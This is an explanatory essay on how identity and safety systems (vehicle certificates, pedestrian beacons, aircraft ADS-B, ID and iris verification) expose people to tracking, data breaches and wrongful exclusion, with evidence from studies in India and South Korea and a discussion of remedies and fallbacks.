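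Each certificate also needs its own key, because a repeated key would link the certificates. The car keeps a secret number *a* and sends the registration authority *A* = *aG*, where *G* is a public point on a mathematical curve. Nobody can feasibly calculate *a* from *A*. For certificate *i*, the registration authority calculates *A* + *f*(*i*)*G*, using a formula *f* that the car supplied. The certificate authority then adds *cG*, where *c* is a fresh random number that it encrypts for the car. The finished private key is *a* + *f*(*i*) + *c*, and only the car has all three parts. The registration authority never learns *c*, so it can't recognise the finished public key on the road.

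At least two organisations would have to collude to track a car from inside the system. Europe's design separates the same roles, with one authority for long-term identities and another for pseudonyms, according to *The Key to Intelligent Transportation* (2016). It also includes a resolution authority, which can have a pseudonym traced to a vehicle. The system proposed in *SECMACE* (2017) keeps the link between short-term and long-term identities "for accountability". The division therefore protects drivers from a thief or a curious employee at one organisation, but not from a government that can give orders to all the organisations.

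### Following a car through a change of name

A beacon message also has to contain a position. A car at 50 km/h that sends ten messages a second moves 1.4 metres between them. If one certificate disappears and another appears 1.4 metres further on, at the same speed and in the same lane, a listener can connect them without cryptography. *Survey on Misbehavior Detection in Cooperative Intelligent Transportation Systems* (2016) calls this implicit linkability. The car could stop transmitting while it changes certificates, but in three seconds it would travel 42 metres without sending a signal to drivers who may be relying on it.

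Brecht and colleagues acknowledge that unlinkability "is not a binary property". Someone who records every message can reconstruct a car's route. The researchers' system aims to stop listeners at two distant places from working out that the same car passed both. It does not cover large networks of listening posts, and they say that countering these may require legal regulation.

Tracking a vehicle may not require a large network of listening stations. Petit (2015), in *Self Driving And Connected Cars*, reported an experiment at the University of Twente in the Netherlands that used two stations to track a campus security vehicle. The stations placed it in the correct zone of the campus, residential or business, 78 percent of the time. *A survey on pseudonym changing strategies for Vehicular Ad-Hoc Networks* (2017) discusses the experiment alongside earlier studies by Buttyán and colleagues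 and by Wiedersheim and colleagues.

| Study | What the listener covered | Success in tracking |
|---|---|---|
| **Petit, on campus** | 2 stations | 40% |
| **Petit, on campus** | 8 stations | 90% |
| **Buttyán and colleagues** | Half the road intersections | 90% |
| **Wiedersheim and colleagues** | Everything | Almost 100% |

The campus stations cost $550 each, and the researchers thought a few hundred thousand dollars would buy enough to cover a small city, according to VCANA Global. The survey cites the campus figures as evidence that changing pseudonyms doesn't work. Petit seems to have seen the changes as a modest further obstacle to tracking. He estimated that 50 percent more stations would make up for a change every five minutes, Softpedia (2015) reported.

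A stronger defence is the mix-zone, an area such as a junction where cars encrypt their messages against outsiders and change certificates before they leave. If five indistinguishable cars enter, the listener has a one in five chance of picking the right one as it leaves. After three such zones, the chance is one in 125. But a car that goes through alone has no others to mix with, which is why *Cooperative Location Privacy in Vehicular Networks* (2020) found tracking easier outside the rush hour. Cars also had few chances to mix, since 36 percent changed certificates only once on their trip.

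The same paper proposes adding decoy messages from cars that don't exist. With enough decoys, the chance of linking two pseudonyms became very low. Real cars then need a reliable way to recognise the decoys so that they don't brake for them.

### A walker with one route

All these studies followed vehicles. The way the attack works suggests that a pedestrian would be harder to hide. At 7.40 in the morning, a side street may contain only one person with a beacon, leaving no one else to confuse her with. Even if her phone went silent for a full minute, she would reappear only about 80 metres away at average walking speed.

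A new certificate hides very little if the European message marks her as a wheelchair user, because she may be the only one on the street. Her phone would also have to erase the past positions from the message each time it changed certificates.

Her routine identifies her even if every change works perfectly, because a track from the same front door to the same office each morning shows where she lives and works. A car's track often ends in a car park, but hers continues to the door of the clinic. *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), by Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues, examined phone records from 1.5 million people and found that four approximate places and times were enough to single out 95 percent of them.

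A pedestrian has more privacy to lose than a driver, whose number plate is already visible to every roadside camera. Her phone company knows roughly where she is, but a beacon on her phone would give a more precise position to anyone nearby with a receiver. The phone could reduce this risk by transmitting only when it detects a car's signal. It would then not transmit on footpaths or indoors, although someone trying to track her could imitate a car's signal to trigger it.

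### From separating aircraft to billing them

Aviation has long used a safety beacon without these protections. Aircraft with ADS-B Out broadcast a code that normally stays the same, and the US registry has traditionally let anyone look up the owner. Volunteers with cheap receivers send the signals to websites that map flights live. In December 2022, Twitter suspended a student's account that posted the movements of Elon Musk's jet. The FAA offers some owners temporary codes, but an aircraft that leaves its usual hangar under a new code can still be identified by where it started, like the walker leaving her front door.

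More than 100 US airports have joined PlanePass, a billing programme that uses ADS-B and other data to identify aircraft and invoice their operators, according to AIN's *Airports Using ADS-B Tracking To Assess Aircraft Fees Still Draws Ire* (2026). Jim Coon of the pilots' association AOPA says airports are free to charge fees but should not use a safety tool to do it. The airports reply that they are collecting fees that already exist, an argument that Todd Hauptli, who heads the airport executives' association, made to Congress, AVweb reported.

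The pilots' complaint is about both money and safety. In FLYING's *FAA Administrator on ADS-B Billing*, Bryan Bedford, the administrator, warned against uses of the data that could encourage pilots to disable the equipment. If a pilot turns off a transmitter to avoid a landing fee, other aircraft lose a way to detect that plane. Using the signal for a second purpose can therefore reduce the protection it was meant to provide.

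Legislators have restricted uses of ADS-B data one at a time. In 2024, Congress barred the FAA from using the data to investigate pilots, according to AIN's *AOPA Asks FAA to Block ADS-B Tracking for Fees* (2024). Florida and Montana banned its use for billing, and Louisiana followed in June 2026. The Florida and Louisiana bans cover only aircraft under 12,500 pounds. According to Ryan's *Consumer Group Targets ADS-B Billing Restriction in ALERT Act* (2026), a House bill, the ALERT Act, would have required the owner's consent before anyone used the data to identify an aircraft in order to raise revenue.

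The Senate's rival bill, the ROTOR Act, had no such limit in October. On 7 December 2026, negotiators announced a combined version, which both chambers still had to pass. It would require most aircraft that must broadcast to also carry receivers by the end of 2031. *Congress Reaches Deal On ROTOR Act, Expanding ADS-B In Requirements* (Walsh, 2026) lists no restriction on billing among the combined bill's provisions.

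The bill does restrict secrecy. It follows a January 2025 collision near Washington between an airliner and an army helicopter, which killed 67 people. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Deal Reached on Bipartisan ROTOR ACT* (2026), the military had used an exemption for sensitive missions to fly near the airport without transmitting. The bill would end that exemption for routine flights. Flying without transmitting made military aircraft harder to track, but it also deprived other pilots of a warning.

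These laws bind the FAA or an airport's billing office, but they don't stop anyone, including a stalker or a foreign government, from receiving the broadcasts.

### Identity documents that stayed in the files

An identity check doesn't broadcast anything, so the main danger is the data that the company and its contractors keep. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers had broken into a contractor's customer support system. About 70,000 users may have had photos of their government IDs exposed, according to SecurityWeek's *Discord Says 70,000 Users Had IDs Exposed in Recent Data Breach*. The hackers claimed to have more than two million photos, and a malware researcher quoted by Cyber Daily put the figure at 2,185,151, but Discord stood by its own count.

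The contractor had used the photos to review age appeals, so some of the victims were probably adults who had sent an ID after an age check wrongly flagged them. A company can run a careful automatic check and still collect documents through its help desk whenever the check fails.

Earlier that year, hackers had taken about 72,000 images from Tea, an app on which women share warnings about men they have dated. About 13,000 were selfies and photo IDs that users had submitted for verification. Tea had told users it would delete these photos after the check.

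Discord announced wider age checks in February 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that in one limited test, Discord allowed the information users submitted to stay on file for up to seven days. The same article reported that front-end files from Persona, which also checks identities for OpenAI and Anthropic, had been found online. These files are the code for the part of a website that users see, so this exposure was much less serious than the theft of the Discord IDs.

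People can replace a stolen passport, but they can't replace an iris. This is one reason regulators have paid so much attention to World.

### What regulators held against World

Bavaria's data protection authority, BayLDA, handled World's case for the EU because World's only establishment in the European Economic Area is in Bavaria. BayLDA (2025) found that World had stored iris codes as plain text from July 2023 to May 2024. It ordered World to erase the codes, obtain explicit consent for future comparisons and let users have their data erased.

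World had argued that the codes weren't personal data because it hadn't linked them to names or World IDs, and because outsiders couldn't recreate them without an Orb and a secret algorithm. It said it was establishing only that each user was "a person", not which person. BayLDA rejected the argument. A system that can recognise the same eye a year later singles out an individual, even without a name.

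Other authorities objected mainly to how World obtained consent. Smalley (2025) reports in *Thailand bans World iris scans, orders company to delete data* that Thai regulators found both the scans and the cryptocurrency payments unlawful. Biometric Update's *Spain is the latest country to block Worldcoin over data protection concerns* gives the Spanish regulator's grounds, and Invezz (2025) and GZERO Media's *What’s up with Worldcoin?* cover several other countries.

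| Place | Main objection | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| **Spain** | Poor information, minors' data, no way to withdraw consent | Suspended in March 2024; deletion ordered that December |
| **Bavaria, for the EU** | Insecure storage, no explicit consent, no proper right to erasure | Orders issued in December 2024; World appealed |
| **Portugal** | Minors' data, poor information | Suspended in March 2024 |
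| **Hong Kong** | Excessive collection | Operations stopped in May 2024 |
| **Brazil** | Payment undermined free consent | Banned, as of November 2025 |
| **Kenya** | No proper impact assessment, consent obtained with payments | Court ordered deletion in May 2025 |
| **Indonesia** | Registration irregularities | Banned, as of November 2025 |
| **Philippines** | Payment undermined free consent | Banned, as of November 2025 |
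| **Colombia** | Breaches of data-protection law | Suspension and deletion ordered in November 2025 |
| **Thailand** | Unlawful collection and payment | Banned in November 2025; 1.2 million scans to be deleted |

These cases show that World often failed to satisfy privacy law. None was based on a theft of iris codes, and none showed that World tracked anyone. World said it had followed Thai rules, and opponents of the ban planned to challenge it in court.

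Spain has also acted against more conventional identity companies. Yoti stopped distributing its digital ID app there in September 2026 after a €950,000 fine over biometric data (Rijo, 2026, *Yoti halts its Digital ID app in Spain on September 10*). Yoti has appealed.

### What each remedy leaves exposed

Companies and governments have tried several ways to prevent these problems, but each works against only some threats. Metadata here means information about a signal, such as its time, place or the internet address it came from.

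| Remedy | What it stops | Metadata | Compelled disclosure | Later change of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Changing pseudonyms** | Tracking by certificate alone | Position and timing still connect messages | The authorities can jointly identify a sender | The operator can make changes less frequent |
| **Proof made on the device** | Theft from a central database | The service still sees an internet address and a time | Police can demand the phone | An update can make the app send more |
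| **Deletion** | Theft or reuse of old records | Logs may survive | A court can order a company to stop deleting | Nobody can reuse what has gone |
| **Split database** | Theft from one holder | Each comparison can leave a log entry | An order to every holder succeeds | The holders can agree to run a new search |
| **Legal limit on purpose** | Open misuse by those the law binds | The law can cover it | Most limits make exceptions for courts or police | Legislators can amend the limit |

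Covid contact-tracing apps are the closest comparison to pedestrian beacons, because they had phones broadcast changing identifiers to other phones nearby. In Singapore's TraceTogether, the government held the key that turned identifiers back into phone numbers. A minister promised in 2020 that the data was purely for contact tracing. In January 2021 the government acknowledged that police could obtain it for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. Parliament then limited police use to serious crimes. Apple and Google's system, which many other countries adopted, matched contacts on the phone, and no government held a key to the identifiers.

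Both systems changed identifiers frequently, so the important difference was who could reverse the change. Zero-knowledge proofs offer the same advantage in identity checks, since the service receives an answer and never holds the document. They can't do as much for a beacon, because a pedestrian's phone can prove that it is authorised without identifying itself but still has to reveal where it is.

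**Deletion** is the most complete protection against a later change of use, provided the company really deletes the data. The Tea case shows why a promise to delete isn't enough. A court can also override an honest policy. In May 2025, an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted, and the requirement lasted several months.

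Deletion also conflicts with the rule of one account per person. Suppose a forum bans Ben, and he asks World to erase his iris code. If World deletes it completely, he can visit an Orb again, receive a new secret and rejoin the forum under a new tag. World told BayLDA that relying on users' consent would "fatally defeat the purpose" of its system. As a compromise, every code could expire after, say, two years, along with the credential it supports. Ben could then return after two years, and everyone else would have to enrol again.

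**Split databases.** In May 2024 World replaced its plain-text codes with random-looking shares held by separate organisations. One holder was World's own European subsidiary. Contracts with the subsidiary and with Tools for Humanity, which makes the Orb, penalised combining the shares. This separation was weaker than in the American certificate system, which requires independent organisations. World later announced outside holders, including universities. BayLDA ordered World to erase the shares it had collected up to December 2024, so splitting the codes didn't exempt them from privacy law.

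Even fully independent holders can't prevent every search, because the system is designed to check whether an eye is already enrolled. A government that could compel the holders to run that check could put a detainee in front of an Orb and learn whether the person had a World ID, without anyone combining the shares. It would not learn which accounts the person had opened with that ID.

**Legal limits.** Laws can restrict data that no technology can hide, such as an aircraft's position. They can also restrict metadata and the use of recordings of drivers or workers. But data thieves ignore these laws, and most promises to keep data private make an exception for the government. Anthropic, for example, says users' identity data stays with the user, Persona and Anthropic, except where it must respond to valid legal processes.

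Penalties also have to be large enough to deter violations. BayLDA attached payments of €50,000 or €5,000 to its individual orders. If World ignored every order, it would owe €440,000, less than one percent of the $52 million it raised in July 2026. But BayLDA reserved the right to impose separate fines, which can be far higher under EU law.

Beacons work by broadcasting a position, so another way to limit tracking is to shorten their range. In the earlier example of a child behind a van, the car was about 43 metres away when the warning came, two seconds before the driver could see her. A beacon for streets like that might need a range of only about 60 metres, although faster roads would need more. Halving a beacon's range cuts the area each listening post can cover to a quarter, so a tracker would need about four times as many posts to cover a whole town. A better antenna could recover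 some of the lost range.

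## Who is shut out, and what is lost with anonymity

None of these privacy protections helps someone who can't send the signal at all. People end up outside a check in three ways. Some have nothing to show, such as a child without a phone or an adult without papers. Some have everything the check asks for, and it wrongly refuses them. And some could pass but won't take part, perhaps because they are hiding from a violent relative. The service usually can't tell these people from one another, or from the spammer it wanted to stop, because all it has in each case is a failed or abandoned check. (A check that works perfectly can also exclude people on purpose, as the US government intended in June 2026 when it ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners.)

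### People with nothing to show

More than 800 million people have no official proof of identity, down from 850 million in 2021 and just over a billion in 2017, according to World Bank figures published by eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on online commerce. The World Bank surveys adults and relies on birth registrations for children. Many of the 800 million are children whose births were never registered, according to Biometric Update's *New World Bank data shows 800M people worldwide still lack legal identity*, so a passport check on adults would exclude fewer people today than the total suggests.

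Checks that require a digital ID exclude far more people. About 2.9 billion have no digital ID they can use for online transactions, and the gaps in identification are worst for women, rural communities and less educated people, according to UN ESCAP's *Global Progress in Identification*. Some of them have a physical card, which they could photograph for a company such as Persona if they had a good enough phone.

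Phone ownership is also uneven across age groups. In 2023 the Pew Research Center found that 97 percent of Americans aged 18 to 29 owned a smartphone, but only 76 percent of those aged 65 and over did. The British regulator Ofcom reported in 2024 that about a quarter of children aged five to seven had one. Phone beacons would therefore do least for small children, whom some detection software misses more often, and for older people, who are more likely to die if a car hits them.

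### Real people whom the check refuses

The US General Services Administration, which buys technology for the federal government, has tested five commercial identity checks of the kind AI companies use. *A large-scale study of performance and equity of commercial remote identity verification* (Fatima, Schuckers and colleagues, 2024) reports results for 3,991 people who photographed an identity document and took a selfie on their own phones, once for each product. Everyone in these results was who they claimed to be, so every refusal was an error.

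| Product (code name) | Wrongly refused | Margin | Groups outside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Marmot** | 10.5% | ± 4.5 points | None |
| **Badger** | 14.3% | ± 7.9 points | None |
| **Wombat** | 14.6% | ± 4.9 points | Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, refused less often |
| **Dingo** | 15.8% | ± 5.5 points | Black participants and those with the darkest skin, refused more often |
| **Hedgehog** | 53.1% | ± 8.2 points | None |

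The researchers called a product inequitable only if a group's rate differed from the average by more than the margin, which they set wide enough that chance alone would rarely produce such a gap. Badger could have refused 22 percent of one group and still passed, so "none" means only that the study found no clear difference. Three of the other products came close to exceeding the margin for people with the darkest skin, a group of only 576.

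The true rates could be higher, because the results leave out people who gave up partway through. They could also be lower in practice, because participants weren't told whether they had passed and so had no reason to try again. If each attempt failed independently, a second try would cut Marmot's rate from 10.5 percent to about 1 percent. But a scratched licence or a poor camera would still be a problem on the second try, and the blind Claude user who posted on AppleVis failed his face check repeatedly.

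Part of the difference between groups comes from how photos are taken. NIST's *FRTE Demographics* explains that poor lighting can underexpose dark skin or overexpose pale skin, and that a badly placed camera can fail on very tall or very short people. Better cameras and lighting would reduce these wrongful refusals.

False matches between two different people are harder to fix, because they happen even with perfect photographs when the software's training data included few people from a group. Verihubs, an identity-verification company, cites a NIST example in which software mistook two Polish men aged 35 to 50 for each other once in 25,000 comparisons and, at the same setting, mistook two Nigerian women aged 65 and over for each other about once in 35.

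A false match lets an impostor in when a bank compares a selfie with a passport, but it turns away a real newcomer as a duplicate when a system allows each person to enrol only once. At a false match rate of one in 35, a woman joining a system with 35 others from that group would have a 64 percent chance of matching at least one of them. A designer would choose a much stricter setting for this purpose, and irises are easier to tell apart than faces. But if one group has more false matches than another, the system will turn away that group's members first as it grows.

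### Age checks that turn adults away on purpose

Software that estimates age from a face can be wrong by years. A service closed to under-18s may therefore admit people immediately only if the software estimates that they are at least 25, and ask everyone else for more evidence. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation*, Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues (2024) measured the burden this safety margin creates. The table gives their August 2025 results for one of the most accurate algorithms, from the company Regula.

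| How old someone must look | Under-18s let in | Adults sent for another check |
|---|---|---|
| **22** | 2.1% | 6.9% |
| **25** | 0.3% | 12.6% |
| **28** | 0.1% | 19.0% |
| **31** | 0.1% | 25.5% |

The last column assumes equal numbers of adults of every age from 18 to 71. Seven of those 54 ages are below 25, so even a perfect algorithm would send 13 percent of adults to another check at the second setting. The burden comes mainly from the margin itself and falls on young adults. The next check usually requires a document, so a 19-year-old without one is shut out even if the software estimated her age correctly.

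The errors also differ by sex and place of birth. At the 25 setting, Regula's algorithm wrongly let in about 7 percent of 17-year-old girls born in East Africa and 2 percent of those born in Eastern Europe, but almost no boys from either region. An algorithm that overestimates girls' ages probably also inconveniences fewer women. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that one algorithm tested in 2026 failed to clear 6.0 percent of women and 12.8 percent of men, and that differences between groups are shrinking in the newest algorithms.

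### One percent of 100 million

A wrongful refusal rate of 1 percent would be about a tenth of the best rate in the American study. Among 100 million users, a million people would still be wrongly refused. If everyone had to pass again each year and the errors were independent, about 9.6 million would be wrongly refused at least once in ten years.

If all million appeal and a reviewer spends ten minutes on each case, the reviews would take about 167,000 hours, or roughly 100 people working full-time for a year. At $30 an hour, that would cost $5 million, or 5 cents for each of the 100 million users. With Marmot's rate of 10.5 percent, it would cost about 53 cents per user. A company that charges $20 a month can easily pay for this, but a free service might find it harder.

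### Food rations in Jharkhand

The best evidence on how a strict identity check affects people who are entitled to pass it comes from ration shops in the Indian state of Jharkhand. India's public distribution system sells heavily subsidised grain to poor households through licensed dealers, some of whom divert it for sale elsewhere. To stop this, the state put fingerprint readers in the shops. A household could then collect its ration only if a member's fingerprint matched their record in Aadhaar, the national biometric ID system.

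Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar (2025) studied the results in *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs*. The state let them randomly choose 87 of 132 sub-districts to get the readers first, in an area with about 15 million beneficiaries. They asked households what they had received and compared the answers with what the government had sent to the shops.

The fingerprint check alone didn't measurably reduce theft. The average household received about as much as before, but its costs of collecting the ration, including time, rose by about 17 percent. Among the 23 percent of households that had not linked an Aadhaar number to their ration card, benefits fell by about 10 percent.

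The check probably failed to stop theft because it addressed the wrong kind. A fingerprint reader prevents a dealer from inventing a customer, but he can still take a real customer's fingerprint, record 25 kilos and hand over 20.

In July 2017 the state also began using the readers' records to decide how much grain to send. If a dealer had recorded giving out less than he received, officials assumed he still had the rest and cut his next delivery. The government sent out much less grain as a result. Most of the reduction was grain that dealers had been diverting, but about a fifth to a third was food that households had been receiving. Some dealers had presumably already sold the missing stock, so they passed the shortage on to their customers. After complaints, the state suspended the policy within months.

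Officials also cancelled ration cards that they believed were fake. In a sample the researchers checked, nearly nine in ten cancelled cards belonged to real households. Across all the reforms, 1.5 to 2 million legitimate beneficiaries lost access to benefits at some point.

Jean Drèze and his co-authors object, in Ideas for India's *Balancing corruption and exclusion*, that summaries of the study suggested an experiment had shown a fall in theft. They are right about the design, because the randomised comparison found no such fall and the later savings come from comparing the months before and after the new delivery rule. Still, a sudden drop when the rule began is fairly good evidence that the rule caused it.

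A biometric check doesn't have to exclude people on this scale. The same researchers had earlier run a randomised trial of biometric smartcards in Andhra Pradesh, where officials could keep paying people who had no card. Theft from a public employment scheme fell by about 40 percent, and the researchers found no sign that people lost access. They blame most of the harm in Jharkhand on how officials managed the change.

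The two states also differed in who bore the loss when an identity check failed. In Andhra Pradesh, the government paid the person anyway and accepted some risk of fraud. In Jharkhand, the household went without grain, and the state recorded a saving. The state couldn't tell from its accounts whether that grain would have gone to a thief or to a hungry family. A company will make the same mistake if it counts everyone who fails an identity check as a fraudster it has stopped.

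### What anonymity protects

Some people could easily pass a check but would lose their anonymity by doing so. A civil servant who finds falsified accounts may want to ask an AI model how the law treats whistleblowers before deciding whether to report them. A teenager may want to ask whether what an uncle does counts as abuse. Someone with an embarrassing illness may want advice before telling a doctor. The check can harm these people even if nobody looks at the record, because the fear that someone will look can stop them from asking.

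A blogger who criticises her employer mostly needs to hide her name from readers, but one who criticises the police also needs to hide it from the website, because the police can order the website to reveal it. A personhood credential can hide a blogger's name from both readers and the website, while a passport check hides it only from readers.

Defenders of identification reply that anonymity also protects people who threaten and defame others. The victims may stop posting, so anonymity can discourage speech as well as enable it. South Korea acted on this argument for five years.

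### South Korea's real-name rule

*SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012) reports that South Korea's real-name law had support from both main parties after a series of celebrity suicides that people linked to malicious comments. From July 2007, websites with more than 300,000 visitors a day had to verify the identity of anyone who posted. In 2009 the government lowered the threshold to 100,000, which raised the number of sites covered from 37 to 153. *Internet identity verification rule struck down in 2012* (Open Net, 2023) explains that people could still post under a pseudonym, but the site had to store their details for investigators. They could therefore stay anonymous to other users but not to the state.

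The regulator's figures, which showed only a small fall in malicious comments, had no control group. Cho and Kim made a better comparison in *Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors*. They counted posts containing any of 34 swear words on two political forums, one where people used pseudonyms and one that had always displayed real names. They compared the 60 days before and after the law with the same period in 2006, when nothing changed.

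| Posts with swear words | First 60 days | Next 60 days |
|---|---|---|
| **Pseudonym forum, 2007 (law begins)** | 5.16% | 3.71% |
| **Pseudonym forum, 2006** | 5.95% | 6.68% |
| **Real-name forum, 2007 (law begins)** | 4.66% | 4.71% |
| **Real-name forum, 2006** | 6.88% | 5.17% |

On the pseudonym forum, the share fell by 1.45 points in 2007 after rising by 0.73 points in 2006. If it would otherwise have risen by the same amount in 2007, the law reduced swearing by about 2.2 points, or roughly 40 percent. That is a much larger effect than the regulator's figures suggest.

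However, the law doesn't seem to have reformed the people who were already swearing. Of those who swore on the pseudonym forum in the month before the law began, 32 percent did so again in the month after, compared with 30 percent over the same period in 2006. The most frequent posters swore less as a group after the law, but when Cho and Kim followed individuals, frequent posters who had sworn before became more likely to do it again. Changes in who was posting may explain much of the overall fall. On the newspaper's forum, which displayed real names, nearly 5 percent of posts still contained swear words.

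The evidence that speech was lost is equally mixed. Daily posts on the pseudonym forum fell from 462 to 388 in the first three weeks, though the number of people posting barely changed. Over six months, posting rose again, probably because of political events. A count of posts can't show whether the missing ones were insults or criticism of the government.

In July 2011, hackers stole the personal details of about 35 million people from the company behind the websites Nate and Cyworld. Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012) presents the breach as a consequence of the rule. That is only partly fair, because most large Korean sites already checked identities at sign-up. But the law required them to keep doing so, and a site that wanted to hold less data could not legally do so.

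Foreign services could avoid identity checks more easily. Facebook and Twitter were exempt, according to Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2012* (2012). In 2009, YouTube disabled uploads for users whose country setting was Korea instead of checking their identities. An abusive poster could move to a foreign site.

On 23 August 2012, the Constitutional Court unanimously struck down the rule. Lee reported the court's finding that fear of punishment discouraged people from expressing dissent. The court also found that the law had done little to curb defamation, according to JURIST's *South Korea high court overturns real name requirement for posting online* (2012). It has since allowed narrower rules. In 2022 it voted five to four to uphold identity checks on message boards run by public institutions, Choi reported in *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System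 on Public Institution*.

### Whether people ask an AI less when it knows their name

No published experiment appears to have tested whether people ask an AI system fewer sensitive questions after an identity check. The nearest evidence comes from other settings. In 2014, Gale Lucas and colleagues had people answer personal questions from an animated interviewer. Those who believed a computer was running it were less afraid to reveal things about themselves than those who believed a person was. Jonathon Penney found that views of terrorism-related Wikipedia articles fell by a fifth or more after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US government surveillance in 2013.

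Both results suggest that people hold back when they think someone may be watching, but neither involved showing an ID. A user who already pays by credit card may not feel much more exposed after a passport check. An AI company could test whether an ID check has this effect by introducing it for a random half of new users and comparing how often each half asks about topics such as abuse or addiction. It could use only totals, so that researchers never read anyone's questions. It would also have to count people who leave at the check, since they may have the most sensitive questions.

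### Ways in for people who fail

A fallback gives someone who fails the main check another way to use the service. Each kind helps different people and is open to different attacks.

| Fallback | Whom it helps most | Cost in security | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Human review** | People with documents that the software refused | Criminals can deceive or bribe reviewers | Wages, delays, more copies of documents to steal |
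| **Vouching** | People without documents | Dishonest members can vouch for invented people | Someone who knows no member still can't join |
| **Several issuers** | People who lack one kind of ID | Someone with several IDs can open several accounts | The service has to monitor every issuer |
| **Reduced service without a check** | Everyone, including people who refuse checks | Attackers get whatever the basic service offers | Some people never get full access |

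If the main check stops 99 percent of impostors and reviewers stop only 80 percent, impostors who know this will all go to the reviewers, and the system will stop only 80 percent. But a slow fallback can still protect a service against mass abuse, because a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts can't sit through 10,000 video interviews, while an honest user needs only one. It protects much less against a hacker who also needs only one account, so reviewers should be strictest about access to the most dangerous tools.

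A system can make vouching safer by limiting how many newcomers each member may vouch for and suspending members who vouch for fakes. The option also has to be easy to find. Aadhaar let approved "introducers" vouch for people without papers, but by 2015 only about 0.03 percent of those enrolled had used this route. Most people presumably had some document, though others may never have heard of the option.

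Adding issuers helps less than it seems to, because the same people tend to lack every kind of ID. Someone without a birth certificate will struggle to get a passport, and someone without a passport or identity card may be unable to open a bank account. Suppose there are 100 million users, and 10 percent lack each of three credentials. If the gaps were unrelated, only 0.1 percent would lack all three, or 100,000 people. If half of those who lack the first credential also lack the second, and 80 percent of those who lack both also lack the third, 4 percent would lack all three, or 4 million people.

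A reduced service is usually the safest option for an AI company because it doesn't create a second route to the dangerous features. OpenAI's Daybreak tiers already work this way. This approach hurts honest people who can never qualify, such as a security researcher in a country where OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak. She has to defend her network with weaker tools, while an attacker can download an open-weight model that won't refuse any request.

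A family can't live on a reduced ration while it waits for an appeal. When a refusal could do serious harm within days, helping first and checking later makes more sense. A ration shop could hand over the grain, write the household's name in a register and have an inspector visit before the next month's delivery. A false claimant would then gain at most one month's grain. A pedestrian without a beacon has no time to appeal, so cars have to be able to detect her without one.
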